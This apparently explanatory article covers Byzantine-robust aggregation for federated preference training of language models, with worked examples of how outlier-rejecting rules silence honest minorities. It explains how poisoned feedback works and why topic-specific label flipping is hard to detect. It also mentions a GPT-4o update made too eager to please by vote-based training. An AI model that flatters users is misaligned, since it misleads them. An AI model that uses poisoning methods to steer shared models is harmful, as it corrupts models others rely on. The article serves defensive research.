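# How Byzantine-robust aggregation can mistake honest users with unusual preferences for attackers

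## Learning from many users when some may be attackers

Byzantine-robust aggregation methods train one machine-learning model on contributions from many participants when some of them may be faulty or hostile. They limit the influence of any contribution that lies far from the rest, which keeps a few attackers from steering the model but can also shut out an honest participant who wants something most others do not. Jiang, Liu and Sarkar (2026), in *Why Distributed LLM Post-Training and Decentralized Alignment Are Now Essential*, give the example of a community that sincerely distrusts medical institutions and an attacker who spreads medical misinformation. Suppose a chatbot tells people to follow their hospital's advice about a treatment and then asks for a rating. Members of the community rate the answer down because they think the advice is bad. The attacker also rates it down, hoping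 that the chatbot will give other people worse answers, so a system that learns from ratings receives the same thumbs-down from both.

Ratings of this kind shape widely used models. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) describes an April 2025 update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, that added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes. OpenAI began withdrawing the update within days because the model had become too eager to please. The company thought the votes had probably contributed. That case involved no attack, but deliberate manipulation also works. *LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025) showed that a single ordinary user, using only prompts and votes, can lastingly change how a model behaves for everyone. Developers who learn from users therefore have good reason to want some defence.

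### Training without collecting the data

Much of the work on such defences comes from federated learning, a way of training a shared model without moving the participants' raw data. The participants are called clients. McMahan, Moore and colleagues introduced the method at Google in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data* (2016), for private data on phones, such as typed messages and photographs. *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* (Avent, Kairouz and colleagues, 2019) describes two common settings. In one, the clients are phones or other devices, possibly billions of them, and typically 50 to 5,000 take part in each round. In the other, they are organisations such as hospitals, usually no more than a hundred. A community that gathers its members' ratings could also be a client.

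A round of training goes like this:

1. The server selects some clients and sends them the current model.
2. Each selected client trains that model for a while on its own data.
3. The client sends back an update, which is the vector of changes it proposes to the model's parameters (the numbers that fix how the model behaves).
4. The server turns all the updates into one and applies it to the model.

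The function that the server uses in the last step is the aggregation rule. In the standard algorithm, federated averaging or FedAvg, this rule is a weighted mean:

$$\theta_{\text{new}} = \theta + \sum_{k} \frac{n_k}{n}\,\Delta_k$$

Here $\theta$ is the current model, $\Delta_k$ is the update from client $k$, $n_k$ is that client's number of training examples, and $n$ is the total across participating clients. Yang, Kou and colleagues (2026) write the rule in this form in *Federated Agent Optimization*. McMahan and colleagues averaged the clients' whole new models instead, which is equivalent because the weights $n_k/n$ add up to one.

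FedAvg weights each client's update by its number of examples, so a client still affects the result when the majority outvotes it. Suppose two clients with 100 examples each propose to change a parameter by +0.2 and +0.4, and a client with 200 examples proposes −0.1. The server changes the parameter by 0.25 × 0.2 + 0.25 × 0.4 + 0.5 × (−0.1) = +0.1. Without the third client, the increase would have been 0.3.

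### From comparisons to a reward model

To teach a language model what people prefer, developers commonly show users two responses to the same prompt and ask which is better. They then train a reward model on the answers. A reward model takes a prompt $x$ and a response $y$ and returns a number $r(x,y)$, which should be higher for responses that people like more. The link between these numbers and people's choices is usually the Bradley–Terry model, which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, set out as follows:

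$$P(y_1 \text{ preferred to } y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big)$$

where $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$. Only the gap between the two rewards matters. If the gap is zero, the model predicts an even split, and if the first response scores two points higher, it predicts that people will choose that response about 88% of the time. Training adjusts the reward model to make the observed choices as probable as possible, which means minimising the average of

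$$-\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big)$$

over all comparisons, with $y_w$ the response the user chose and $y_l$ the one the user passed over. The developer then trains the language model to produce responses that score well, with a penalty for drifting too far from where it started.

Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues proposed, is the variant that trains the language model on the comparisons directly. It uses the same loss but puts

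$$\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

in place of the reward. Here $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the model in training gives to the response, $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$ is the probability under the starting model, and $\beta$ sets how strongly training holds the model near that start. There is no separate reward model to fit.

With both methods, the comparisons can stay on the user's device. Kim, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Personalized Reward Modeling for LLMs under Preference Heterogeneity*, train a reward model by the four steps above. The server sends out the current reward model, each client trains it further on its own comparisons, and the server takes a weighted average of the results. The federated form of DPO that Jiang and colleagues describe works the same way, except that clients train a small add-on to the language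 model and upload only the changes to that add-on.

The Bradley–Terry formula uses one reward function, although real users have many. *Federated Variational Preference Alignment with Gumbel-Softmax Prior for Personalized User Preferences* (2026) points out that comparisons often reflect personal, cultural and political differences, while existing federated methods fit a single reward model to all of them. Kim and colleagues simulated 40 clients in four equal groups that disagreed about whether answers should be elementary or PhD-level, and humorous or not. Before any tuning to individual clients, the shared model picked the preferred answer 50.4% of the time, about the same as chance, because the opposed preferences had largely cancelled out. When the groups had 15, 15, 5 and 5 clients, it leaned towards the majority's taste. The server used a plain weighted average with no defence against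 attackers, so a minority can lose out even without such a defence.

Most of this is still research. Virtually all preference training today gathers the comparisons in one place, as Jiang and colleagues note and as OpenAI did with its votes. The problem of a user who disagrees with everyone else arises there too, but a developer who holds the comparisons can at least look at them, whereas the server in federated learning works from the updates rather than the comparisons themselves.

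### Byzantine clients and poisoned feedback

In a training round, a client can send an update other than the one it computed. A Byzantine client may send anything, whether through malice or malfunction, and a malicious one is called an attacker. The term "Byzantine" comes from distributed computing, where it covers faults that can produce arbitrary output. Security researchers design for this worst case because a defence that withstands it also withstands milder faults and attacks.

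Avent and colleagues distinguish two ways to attack training. The attacker can tamper with the update, or can tamper with the data and then train on it exactly as instructed. When the data are ratings or comparisons, the second method produces poisoned feedback, which someone submits to change the model rather than to report a preference. A thumbs-down from the attacker is therefore poisoned even if it is identical to an ordinary one from the distrustful community.

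*An Equivalence Between Data Poisoning and Byzantine Gradient Attacks* (Farhadkhani, Guerraoui and colleagues, 2022) proves that, in one setting, poisoned feedback is no weaker an attack than crafted updates, even though the feedback has to go through the normal training procedure. The setting is personalised federated learning, in which each user has their own model tied to a shared one, with convex (bowl-shaped) loss functions. If a user can steer the shared model to some target with crafted updates that settle down over time, the same user can bring it as close to that target as they like with a crafted dataset. Large neural networks do not have convex losses, so the theorem does not cover language models directly, but it is still a reason to doubt that a server is safe as long as clients can only lie about their data.

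A plain mean offers no protection against attackers. Suppose three clients with equal weight are training a model with one parameter, and the two honest clients propose changes of 1 and 2. An attacker who wants the server to make a change of 100 sends 297, because (1 + 2 + 297) / 3 = 100. To get −50, the attacker sends −153. *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning* (Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues, 2017) proves a general result for servers that multiply each update by a fixed non-zero weight and add the results, as FedAvg does. Under any such rule, a single Byzantine client that knows the other updates can make the total equal any vector it chooses. An attacker who cannot see the other updates will miss the exact target, but can still throw the model far off by sending an enormous update.

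The obvious fix is to use a rule on which extreme values have little effect, such as taking the median, the middle of the three numbers. The median is 2 whether the attacker sends 297 or 297 million. If the attacker were replaced by an honest client whose users really want a change of 10, the mean would be about 4.3, but the median would still be 2, the same as with the attacker.

### The two assumptions behind rejecting outliers

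Rules that discount outliers generally assume that most clients are honest and that honest clients' updates resemble one another. Under these assumptions, an update far from the rest is probably not honest.

The majority assumption is usually stated as a limit on the number of Byzantine clients. Blanchard and colleagues' rule requires $2f + 2 < n$, where $n$ is the number of clients and $f$ the number of Byzantine ones, so at most three of ten clients can be Byzantine. Some such limit is hard to avoid, because if most clients coordinate their lies, the server has no basis for favoring the rest.

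The similarity assumption is more demanding. In the strict form used by Blanchard and colleagues, honest updates are independent draws from one distribution, centred on the change that would most quickly reduce the model's error. A data centre operator can arrange this by distributing the training examples among machines at random. Blanchard and colleagues list biases in this distribution of data among the possible causes of Byzantine failure, which makes sense when every machine is supposed to have a fair sample. In federated learning, users' devices don't have fair samples. The data on a phone reflect how its owner uses it, and McMahan and colleagues expected that no single user's data would represent the population. Avent and colleagues warned in their survey that a "long tail of users" might be mistaken for noisy updates.

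Heterogeneity, the usual word for how much honest clients differ, covers two situations that are easily confused. In the first, clients have atypical data. Huang, Ye and colleagues (2023), in *Federated Learning for Generalization, Robustness, Fairness*, mention hospitals that specialise in different diseases. The hospitals' records differ, but their doctors could still agree on the right diagnosis for any given patient. In the second, clients have atypical preferences. They choose differently when shown the same two responses, and no third party can say which of them is mistaken. Farhadkhani and colleagues observe that earlier theory on learning with dishonest collaborators assumed that all honest users would answer every query alike. They call this assumption very unrealistic for tasks such as content moderation, where sincere people disagree about which words are abusive.

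Unusual preferences break the similarity assumption even if every client is honest, and more data does not fix this. When honest updates differ only because of sampling noise, averaging over four times as many examples halves the scatter. But if users' preferences differ between clients, extra comparisons only make each client's update reflect its users' preferences more precisely, and the gap between the updates remains.

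### Sincere users, exaggerators and attackers

An update that lies far from the others may come from any of three kinds of user. One is the atypical honest user, who accurately reports an unusual preference. A fair system would give this user the same weight as anyone else.

The exaggerator also has a real preference but misreports it to get a better result. Someone who mildly prefers short answers might vote down every long one, including those they found useful, because they expect other users to favor long answers. Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, model this as a person who has one reward function but answers comparisons as if they had another, chosen to get the result they want. They treat it as a separate problem from outright data corruption, since an exaggerator responds to incentives and might be honest under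 a different rule. An exaggerator can still do as much damage. They proved that under one existing method of learning from people who disagree, a single strategic participant can, in the worst case, make the resulting model almost arbitrarily bad for the group as a whole. A fair system would count this user's preference too, but only as strongly as they actually hold it.

An attacker's ratings don't reflect any preference about the answers. The attacker submits them for some other purpose, such as promoting a product, spreading a falsehood or spoiling the model, so the aggregation should give them zero weight.

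These three kinds of users should be treated differently, depending on how what they report relates to what they want, but the server receives only the report. Farhadkhani and colleagues point out that when a question has no agreed right answer, a strategic user can always insist that their data are honest, and discarding the data as an outlier may amount to rejecting a minority's point of view. In some cases, it is provably impossible to tell from the updates alone whether a user is being honest. In November 2026, Jiang and colleagues described distinguishing malicious feedback from sincere disagreement as an open problem.

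## What each aggregation rule does with an honest outlier

Some robust aggregation rules discard an outlying update, and others keep it but limit how far it can move the result. Either approach is acceptable when the update comes from an attacker, but when it comes from an honest user with an unusual preference, the choice of rule determines whether that user has any influence on the model.

A small example makes the rules easier to compare. Ten users each send an update for a model with a single parameter:

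- Seven users, the majority, send 0.8, 0.9, 1.0, 1.0, 1.0, 1.1 and 1.2.
- Two sincere users want the opposite and send −1 each.
- One attacker sends −10.

The nine honest updates add up to 5, so their average is 5/9, or about 0.56. Most robustness guarantees are about how close a rule's result is to this average. The attacker's update pulls the plain mean of all ten updates to −0.5, which reverses the direction of the change. The seven majority users average 1.0, so a result close to 1.0 means the two sincere dissenters have lost their influence along with the attacker.

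Three of the rules (the trimmed mean, Krum and Multi-Krum) have a setting for the number of attackers to withstand. The server's operator rarely knows the true number, $f$, so has to assume a number, $\hat f$.

### Median and trimmed mean

The coordinate-wise median handles each parameter separately. For parameter $k$, the server sorts the values that the $n$ clients propose and takes the middle one, or the average of the middle two if $n$ is even:

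$$\text{med}_k = \text{median}(\Delta_{1,k}, \dots, \Delta_{n,k})$$

Here $\Delta_{i,k}$ is the change that client $i$ proposes to parameter $k$. The rule works as long as fewer than half of the clients are Byzantine, and it doesn't need an estimate of how many there are.

In the example, the fifth and sixth values in order are 0.9 and 1.0, so the median is 0.95. Without the two dissenters it would be 1.0, so they move the median by 0.05, compared with 0.44 for the honest average. They would have had the same effect if they had sent 0.85, because only the number of users below the middle matters. When more than half of all clients belong to one group, the minority can shift the median only within that group's range. If all seven majority users had sent exactly 1.0, the dissenters would have had no effect.

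When a model has more than one parameter, taking the median of each parameter separately can discard every client's update. Suppose three honest clients each want to raise a different parameter by 1 and leave the other two unchanged. Each parameter then receives the values 1, 0 and 0, so each median is 0 and the model does not change. The mean would have raised each parameter by a third.

The trimmed mean also works parameter by parameter. The server removes the $\hat f$ largest and the $\hat f$ smallest values and averages the rest:

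$$\text{TM}_k = \frac{1}{n - 2\hat f}\sum_{i \in U_k} \Delta_{i,k}$$

where $U_k$ is the set of clients whose values remain. The rule requires $n \ge 2\hat f + 1$ so that something is left to average. Yin, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning*, who analysed both rules, express the cut as a share of the clients. It must be at least the share of attackers, and they warn that too large a cut can make the result worse.

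Cutting one value from each end of the ten-user example removes −10 and 1.2. The remaining eight values, which still include both dissenters, average 0.475, close to the honest average. Cutting two from each end also removes one dissenter and raises the average to 0.617. Cutting three removes both dissenters along with the attacker, and the average rises to 0.925.

Cutting one value from each end keeps both dissenters only because the attacker's −10 is the lowest value and is removed instead. If the attacker had sent +10, the same cut would have removed one dissenter and given 0.75, and cutting two values from each end would have removed both and given 0.967. Even with no attacker, cutting two values from each end of the nine honest users' values removes both dissenters and gives 0.94.

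When honest clients resemble one another, the median and the trimmed mean both work well. Yin and colleagues divided images of handwritten digits at random among 40 machines, so there was no honest minority with unusual data, and gave two of the machines false labels. Accuracy with the plain mean fell from 88.0% to 76.8%, while the median kept it at 87.2% and the trimmed mean at 86.9%.

In small groups, the trimmed mean and the median can be the same. Malkani (2026), in *Who Pays for Byzantine Robustness?*, points out that with four hospitals and one assumed attacker, or six hospitals and two, the trimmed mean averages only the middle two values, which gives the median.

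### Krum and Multi-Krum

Krum, the rule that Blanchard and colleagues introduced, compares whole updates instead of single parameters. It works as follows:

1. For each update, the server finds the $n - \hat f - 2$ other updates nearest to it.
2. It adds up the squared distances to those neighbours, which gives the update's score.
3. It applies the update with the lowest score and discards all the others.

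In symbols, with $N_i$ for the neighbours of update $i$, the score is

$$s(i) = \sum_{j \in N_i} \|\Delta_i - \Delta_j\|^2$$

Krum requires $n \ge 2\hat f + 3$. With that many clients, every update has at least one honest neighbour even if all the attackers are among its neighbours. *Fixing by Mixing* (2023) uses a version that counts one more neighbour and needs $n \ge 2\hat f + 1$, which is why the published minimum number of clients for Krum varies.

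Set for one attacker, Krum scores each of the ten updates by its seven nearest neighbours. A majority user has only six others in the majority, so the seventh neighbour has to be a dissenter:

| Update | Distance to majority neighbours (squared, summed) | Distance to dissenters (squared, summed) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.38 | 3.24 | 3.62 |
| 0.9 | 0.17 | 3.61 | 3.78 |
| 1.0 | 0.10 | 4.00 | 4.10 |
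| 1.1 | 0.17 | 4.41 | 4.58 |
| 1.2 | 0.38 | 4.84 | 5.22 |
| −1 | 23.26 | 0 | 23.26 |

The attacker's score is about 760. Krum returns 0.8, the majority update closest to the dissenters. The dissenters therefore affect which majority update Krum selects, although neither of their own updates had a realistic chance. If the operator assumes two attackers, each score uses only six neighbours, so the majority users no longer have to count a dissenter among theirs, and Krum returns 1.0.

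Krum always puts a minority at a disadvantage. A group needs at least $n - \hat f - 1$ members to fill each member's neighbour list with like-minded clients, and that is more than half of all clients whenever Krum's client requirement holds. Members of a smaller group have to count some distances to outsiders. Krum can still select one of them if the other clients are scattered widely enough, but then those other clients have no influence on that round's update.

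Multi-Krum softens this by averaging $m$ updates instead of picking one. In the original version, Blanchard and colleagues run Krum, set aside the update it selects, and repeat on the remaining updates until they have $m$. They require $2\hat f + 2 < n - m$, so with ten clients and one assumed attacker, $m$ can be at most five. In the example, the five selected updates are 0.8, 0.9 and the three 1.0s. Their average is 0.94, and it includes none of the dissenters' updates.

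A common version scores the updates only once and keeps the $n - \hat f$ with the lowest scores. This treats the minority much better if the assumed number of attackers is right. With one assumed attacker, it drops only the −10 and returns the honest average, 0.56. With two, it also drops one of the two dissenters and returns 0.75. The dissenters' scores are equal, so a tie-break decides whose update is kept. Blanchard and colleagues' rule for Krum, for example, chooses the smaller identification number. With three assumed attackers, it drops both dissenters and returns 1.0.

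Blanchard and colleagues left open whether scoring only once was safe. In *Byzantine Machine Learning*, Bareilles, Bouaziz and colleagues (February 2026) gave the first proof that it is robust, for $n > 2\hat f$ and any $m$ up to $n - \hat f$. They also constructed a bad case for it, with ten clients and two assumed attackers. Six honest clients send 0, two honest clients send −1 and two attackers send 0.99. Although the assumed number of attackers is exactly right, Multi-Krum keeps both attackers and drops the two honest clients at −1, because the attackers are slightly closer to the main group. It returns about +0.25, while the honest average is −0.25.

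### Geometric median

The geometric median is the point with the smallest total distance to all the updates:

$$\text{GM} = \arg\min_{v} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \|v - \Delta_i\|$$

The geometric median is the point with the smallest total distance to the clients' updates. Because the distances are not squared, every client pulls on the result with the same strength however far away it is, and the median is where the pulls cancel out. Squaring the distances would give the plain mean, on which more distant clients pull harder. No formula gives the geometric median directly, so the server approximates it by repeatedly taking a weighted average of the updates, with each client's weight inversely proportional to its distance from the current estimate. The rule works when fewer than half of the clients are Byzantine, and it does not use an assumed number of Byzantine clients.

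With a single parameter, the geometric median is the ordinary median. In the ten-user example, every point between 0.9 and 1.0 has the same total distance, and the midpoint is again 0.95. At that point, the weighted average gives each dissenter about 0.5% of the total weight, although each is one of ten users. The attacker gets less than 0.1%.

The geometric median differs from the coordinate-wise median only when there are two or more parameters. Suppose three honest clients send (−1, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 3), so only the third wants to change the second parameter. The coordinate-wise median is (0, 0), which ignores the third client. The geometric median is (0, 0.58), and the mean is (0, 1). If the third client were an attacker and sent (0, 300), the mean would jump to (0, 100), but the geometric median would stay at (0, 0.58). In this example, the geometric median gives the third client the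 same limited influence whether it is honest or attacking. For the three clients who each wanted to raise a different parameter, the geometric median raises each parameter by a third, as the mean does.

This protection disappears when the majority agrees closely. If more than half of the clients send the same update, the geometric median is exactly that update, because their combined pull is stronger than everyone else's. *Byzantine-Robust Learning on Heterogeneous Datasets via Bucketing* (Karimireddy, He and Jaggi, 2020) illustrates this with an odd number of honest clients who hold either +1 or −1 in almost equal numbers. With six clients at +1 and five at −1, the average is 0.09, but the coordinate-wise median, the geometric median and Krum all return 1. So 45% of the clients can have no influence on the result, even when there are no attackers. The trimmed mean does much better because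 it removes equally many clients from both sides. With one value cut from each end it returns 0.11, and it reaches 1 only when the cut is so large that a single value remains. The paper's remedy, bucketing, averages small random groups of updates before applying the aggregation rule.

### Centred clipping

Centred clipping excludes nobody. The server starts from a reference point $v$ and limits how far any client can pull away from it:

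$$v_{\text{new}} = v + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} (\Delta_i - v)\,\min\!\left(1, \frac{\tau}{\|\Delta_i - v\|}\right)$$

The server counts an update in full if it lies within the radius $\tau$ of the reference point. If the update lies farther away, the server shortens its difference from that point to length $\tau$ and keeps the direction. Each client can therefore move the result by at most $\tau/n$ in one step. The server can repeat the step from the new point. *Byzantine-Robust Distributed Online Learning* (2023) uses the result of the previous training round as the first reference point.

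Clipping from a starting point of 0 with a radius of 1 turns the majority updates into 0.8, 0.9 and five values of 1, which add up to 6.7. The two dissenters' updates stay at −1 and the attacker's −10 becomes −1, so the attacker counts as much as a dissenter. The total is 6.7 − 3 = 3.7, and dividing by the ten updates gives 0.37. If the server repeats the step, the result rises to 0.51, then 0.55, and settles at 0.57, very near the honest average.

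The radius determines how much influence the dissenters keep. With a radius of 0.5, repeated clipping settles at 0.79, nearer to the majority. With a radius of 2, it settles at 0.33, because the attacker can pull twice as hard as with a radius of 1. A very small radius makes the rule behave like a median, and a very large one turns it into the plain mean. The reference point also matters if the server takes only one step. If it starts at 1.0, where earlier rounds might have left it if the majority dominated them, a single step with radius 1 gives 0.7 instead of 0.37.

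Someone has to choose the radius, and the right value depends on how much honest clients differ, but the server does not have that information. Karimireddy and colleagues call choosing the radius automatically an important open question. In his hospital experiments, Malkani started from the median distance between honest updates and the previous result. With a radius equal to that median, half of the honest clients are at or beyond it, and the most unusual ones lose the largest part of their update.

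The proofs for this rule allow at most 10% of clients to be Byzantine, a lower limit than for the other rules, although people use it with more. Even at 10%, the guarantee in *Byzantine-Robust Distributed Online Learning* permits an error of more than 20 for the ten users above, whereas the actual error after repeated clipping is under 0.02. The bound is therefore too loose to show much about how the rule treats a minority in practice.

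### The assumed number of attackers

Both medians treat the dissenters the same way whatever the operator believes about attackers. With the trimmed mean, Krum and Multi-Krum, the assumed number decides who is lost. For the ten users, of whom one is an attacker and whose honest average is 0.56, the results are:

| Assumed number of attackers | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trimmed mean | 0.475 | 0.617 | 0.925 | 0.95 |
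| Krum | 0.8 | 1.0 | 1.0 | needs 11 clients |
| Multi-Krum, keeping $n - \hat f$ updates | 0.56 | 0.75 | 1.0 | needs 11 clients |

In centred clipping, the operator's assumption about the share of attackers affects the clipping radius rather than being a separate setting. The analysis in *Learning from History for Byzantine Robust Optimization* (2020) uses a radius that grows with the differences between honest updates and is roughly inversely proportional to the square root of the attackers' share, so assuming four times as many attackers roughly halves it. If the operator assumes there are no attackers, the radius is infinite and the server takes a plain average.

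An operator who assumes too few attackers risks ruining the model. In *Trade-off in Estimating the Number of Byzantine Clients in Federated Learning* (October 2025), which they describe as the first systematic analysis of this choice, Chen, Zhang and Huang proved that a rule that is robust at the assumed number of attackers can fail completely if the true number is higher. For some training problems, the error then grows without limit, wherever training starts and whatever fixed step size the clients use. The trimmed mean shows why. If a second attacker joins the ten users and also sends −10, cutting one value from each end leaves one −10 in the average, and the result is −0.69. If both attackers had sent −1,000, the result would have been about −111.

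Guessing too high has a cost as well, which Chen and colleagues measure with a standard definition of robustness. A rule $A$ is robust to $\hat f$ attackers with coefficient $\kappa$ if, for every set $S$ of $n - \hat f$ clients,

$$\big\|A(\Delta_1, \dots, \Delta_n) - \bar\Delta_S\big\|^2 \;\le\; \kappa \cdot \frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{i \in S}\big\|\Delta_i - \bar\Delta_S\big\|^2$$

where $\bar\Delta_S$ is the average update in $S$. The server does not know who is honest, so the condition has to hold for every set that might be the honest one. The left side is then the squared distance between the result and the honest average. On the right, $\kappa$ multiplies the heterogeneity of the honest clients, so the more they differ, the larger the error that the guarantee permits.

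A rule can therefore keep its guarantee and still ignore a minority. In the ten-user example, the heterogeneity is about 0.70, and most of it comes from the two dissenters. Ignoring them and returning 1.0 gives a squared error of about 0.20, which any coefficient above 0.28 allows. For ten clients and one assumed attacker, Chen and colleagues list proven coefficients that work out to 0.84 for the trimmed mean, 5.06 for both medians and 6.75 for Krum.

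In some cases the guarantee even forces a rule to ignore honest clients. Suppose that $n - \hat f$ clients all send the same update. The right side of the inequality is then zero for that set, so the rule must return exactly their update, whatever the remaining $\hat f$ clients send. For example, suppose there are ten honest clients, seven sending 1 and three sending −1, and the operator assumes three attackers. Every rule that satisfies the definition must return 1, although the honest average is 0.4. Centred clipping with a fixed radius does not satisfy the definition, and with a radius of 1, repeated clipping settles at 0.57 in this case.

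Chen and colleagues turn this kind of example into a general bound. When the assumed number is at least as large as the true one, no rule can have a coefficient below

$$\frac{\hat f}{n - f - \hat f}$$

With ten clients and one attacker, this minimum is 0.125 if the operator assumes one attacker, 0.29 if it assumes two, 0.5 if three and 0.8 if four. They also found a rule that stays within 84 times the minimum. The server replaces each update with the average of its $n - \hat f$ nearest updates, including itself, and then applies Krum. The factor of 84 is large, but it doesn't depend on the number of clients, so the formula correctly describes how the unavoidable error grows.

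The error carries over to training. Let $G^2$ be a limit on how much the honest clients' gradients differ (a gradient is the direction and rate at which a client's error changes with the parameters). On some problems, the squared gradient of the honest clients' shared objective, which should fall to zero, stays on average at or above $\hat f G^2/(n - f - \hat f)$ however many rounds the server runs. If the honest clients are alike, $G^2$ is zero and this error from overestimating disappears. These are worst cases, and a particular group of clients can do better. In the ten-user example, the trimmed mean is slightly closer to the honest average with two assumed attackers than with one.

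Chen and colleagues also tested the trimmed mean with 16 clients on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes. In one version, each client had mostly photographs from a few classes, and in another, the clients' mixtures were similar. Attackers sent random noise. The table gives the percentage of test images that the final model classified correctly, where guessing would give 10%:

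| Assumed number of attackers | No attackers, dissimilar clients | No attackers, similar clients | 4 attackers, dissimilar clients | 4 attackers, similar clients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 65.6 | 80.2 | 10.0 | 10.0 |
| 3 | 51.9 | 78.3 | 11.5 | 25.7 |
| 4 | 48.5 | 77.9 | 54.6 | 75.8 |
| 7 | 43.4 | 77.9 | 43.7 | 74.0 |

Assuming three attackers when there were four was nearly as bad as having no defence, at least when clients were dissimilar. Assuming seven when there were none lost 22 percentage points with dissimilar clients but only about 2 with similar ones. With seven assumed attackers, the trimmed mean averages the middle two of 16 values, which gives the median, so the last row also shows the median's results.

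The experiment concerns atypical data. All the clients would agree on what each photograph shows, so excluding some of them makes the model worse at a shared task and lowers its measured accuracy. If clients had atypical preferences instead, an operator who tested the model against the majority's choices could exclude the minority without seeing any drop in accuracy.

Chen and colleagues advise operators never to underestimate the number of attackers, and otherwise to keep their estimate as close to the true number as possible. An unsure operator will therefore lean towards a high estimate, because a single attacker beyond the estimate can ruin the model for everyone, while excluding too many users mostly hurts those who differ from the rest.

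The assumed number of attackers has to rise further when the server samples only some clients in each round, because a round can by chance include far more than the usual share of attackers. Allouah, Farhadkhani and colleagues (2024), in *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning*, worked out how to allow for this. In one experiment, 15 of 150 clients were attackers and the server drew 26 clients in each of 500 rounds. To be 99% sure that no round would exceed the assumed number, they set it to 11 of 26, or 42%, although only 10% of the clients were attackers. They averaged neighbouring updates before trimming, which lets more clients contribute. A plain trimmed mean with the same setting would remove 22 of the 26 values for every parameter and average the remaining four. Allouah and colleagues warn that such filtering may discard minority perspectives.

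## How an unusual preference comes to look like poisoned feedback

The attacker in the ten-user example sent −10 while the sincere dissenters sent −1, so an operator could have noticed the difference in size. An attacker who only submits false ratings doesn't stand out like this, because the normal training procedure produces that attacker's update, which can be identical to the one a sincere user with unusual tastes would send.

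### Opposite tastes and flipped labels

A simple way to poison comparisons is to decide which response is better and then report the other one. To see what this does to the labels, suppose that a user's reward is a weighted sum of features of the response, such as its length and formality:

$$r(x,y) = \theta \cdot \phi(x,y)$$

Here $\phi(x,y)$ lists the features and $\theta$ records how much the user likes or dislikes each one. Under the Bradley–Terry model, this user prefers $y_1$ to $y_2$ with probability $\sigma(\theta \cdot d)$, where $d = \phi(x,y_1) - \phi(x,y_2)$. Now compare two other users:

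- A sincere contrarian has the opposite weights, $-\theta$, and reports honestly. This user picks $y_1$ with probability $\sigma(-\theta \cdot d)$.
- A label-flipping attacker has the weights $\theta$ but reverses every answer, so reports $y_1$ whenever they actually preferred $y_2$. That happens with probability $1 - \sigma(\theta \cdot d)$.

The two probabilities are equal, because $\sigma(-z) = 1 - \sigma(z)$ for any $z$. If the majority's reward for the shorter of two answers is two points higher, a majority user picks it about 88% of the time, while the contrarian and the attacker each pick it about 12% of the time. Since the probabilities match for every pair of answers, a contrarian and an attacker who answer the same questions produce labels with the same distribution. Their updates also have the same distribution, because the training procedure uses only the labels and has no information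 about motives.

If honest users' votes have the same distribution as attackers' votes, no statistical test can distinguish the two groups, however many votes the operator collects. An operator who starts out believing that one in ten of these users is an attacker should still believe that after reading a million of their votes.

Few people disagree with everyone else about everything, and an attacker can also flip labels on only some topics. An attacker who flips labels only on questions about hospitals can produce the same labels as a member of the distrustful community, who may agree with everyone else about recipes and grammar. An attacker can copy any honest user by answering as that user would, and one who flips labels can match an honest user without knowing that the user exists.

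The ambiguity also arises when an observer infers values from behaviour instead of ratings. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, studied an observer who knows exactly how a person behaves and wants to work out what the person values. The observer has to infer both a reward function $R$ and a "planner" $p$, which turns the person's values into behaviour. For any planner, Armstrong and Mindermann define a reversed planner $-p$ that does with $R$ what $p$ would do with $-R$. A person who wants $R$ and pursues it therefore behaves exactly like a person who wants $-R$ and works against it.

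The reversed pair needs only two extra minus signs and is about as simple as the original, so choosing the simpler explanation doesn't settle which is right. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that the observer needs an assumption about how people's values relate to their behaviour, and that observation alone can't supply it. In preference training, the usual assumption is that people report what they like. An operator who rejects outliers keeps that assumption for users near the majority and drops it for the others.

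### One disputed pair

DPO, which skips the separate reward model, makes the effect on the updates easy to follow. Rafailov and colleagues give the gradient of its loss, which for a single comparison is

$$-\beta\,\sigma(-h)\,\big(\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) - \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)\big)$$

where $\theta$ now stands for the language model's parameters. The number $h$ is the chosen response's score minus the rejected one's, with each score given by the log-ratio that DPO puts in place of a reward. It measures how far training has already moved the model towards the user's choice. The weight $\sigma(-h)$ is therefore large when the model still disagrees with the user and small once it agrees. (Jiang and colleagues print the weight as $\sigma(h)$, but they describe it as shrinking once the model separates the two responses, which fits $\sigma(-h)$.)

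Suppose ten users compare the same two responses, A and B, and each takes one training step. Nine prefer A and one prefers B. At the first step the model is identical to the reference model, so $h = 0$ and every user's weight is ½. The nine send the same update, which makes A more likely and B less likely. Swapping the chosen and rejected responses changes only the update's sign, so the tenth user sends the opposite update.

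The mean of the ten is (9 − 1)/10 = 0.8 times the majority's update. The median in every parameter is the majority's value, so a server that uses the median applies the majority's update in full. The geometric median, Krum, and a trimmed mean that cuts one value from each end give the same result. The server receives the same numbers whether the tenth user is an attacker who prefers A and reports B or someone who actually prefers B. Ignoring the report is right in the first case, but in the second it discards a sincere vote.

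The dissenter's update also grows more conspicuous as training continues. Once the model leans towards A, the majority's weight falls and the dissenter's rises. The table shows what each user contributes along the direction that favours A, in units of $\beta$, with $h$ measured from the majority's side:

| $h$ | Each majority user | Dissenter | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | −0.50 | 0.40 | 0.50 |
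| 1 | 0.27 | −0.73 | 0.17 | 0.27 |
| 2 | 0.12 | −0.88 | 0.02 | 0.12 |
| 2.2 | 0.10 | −0.90 | 0 | 0.10 |
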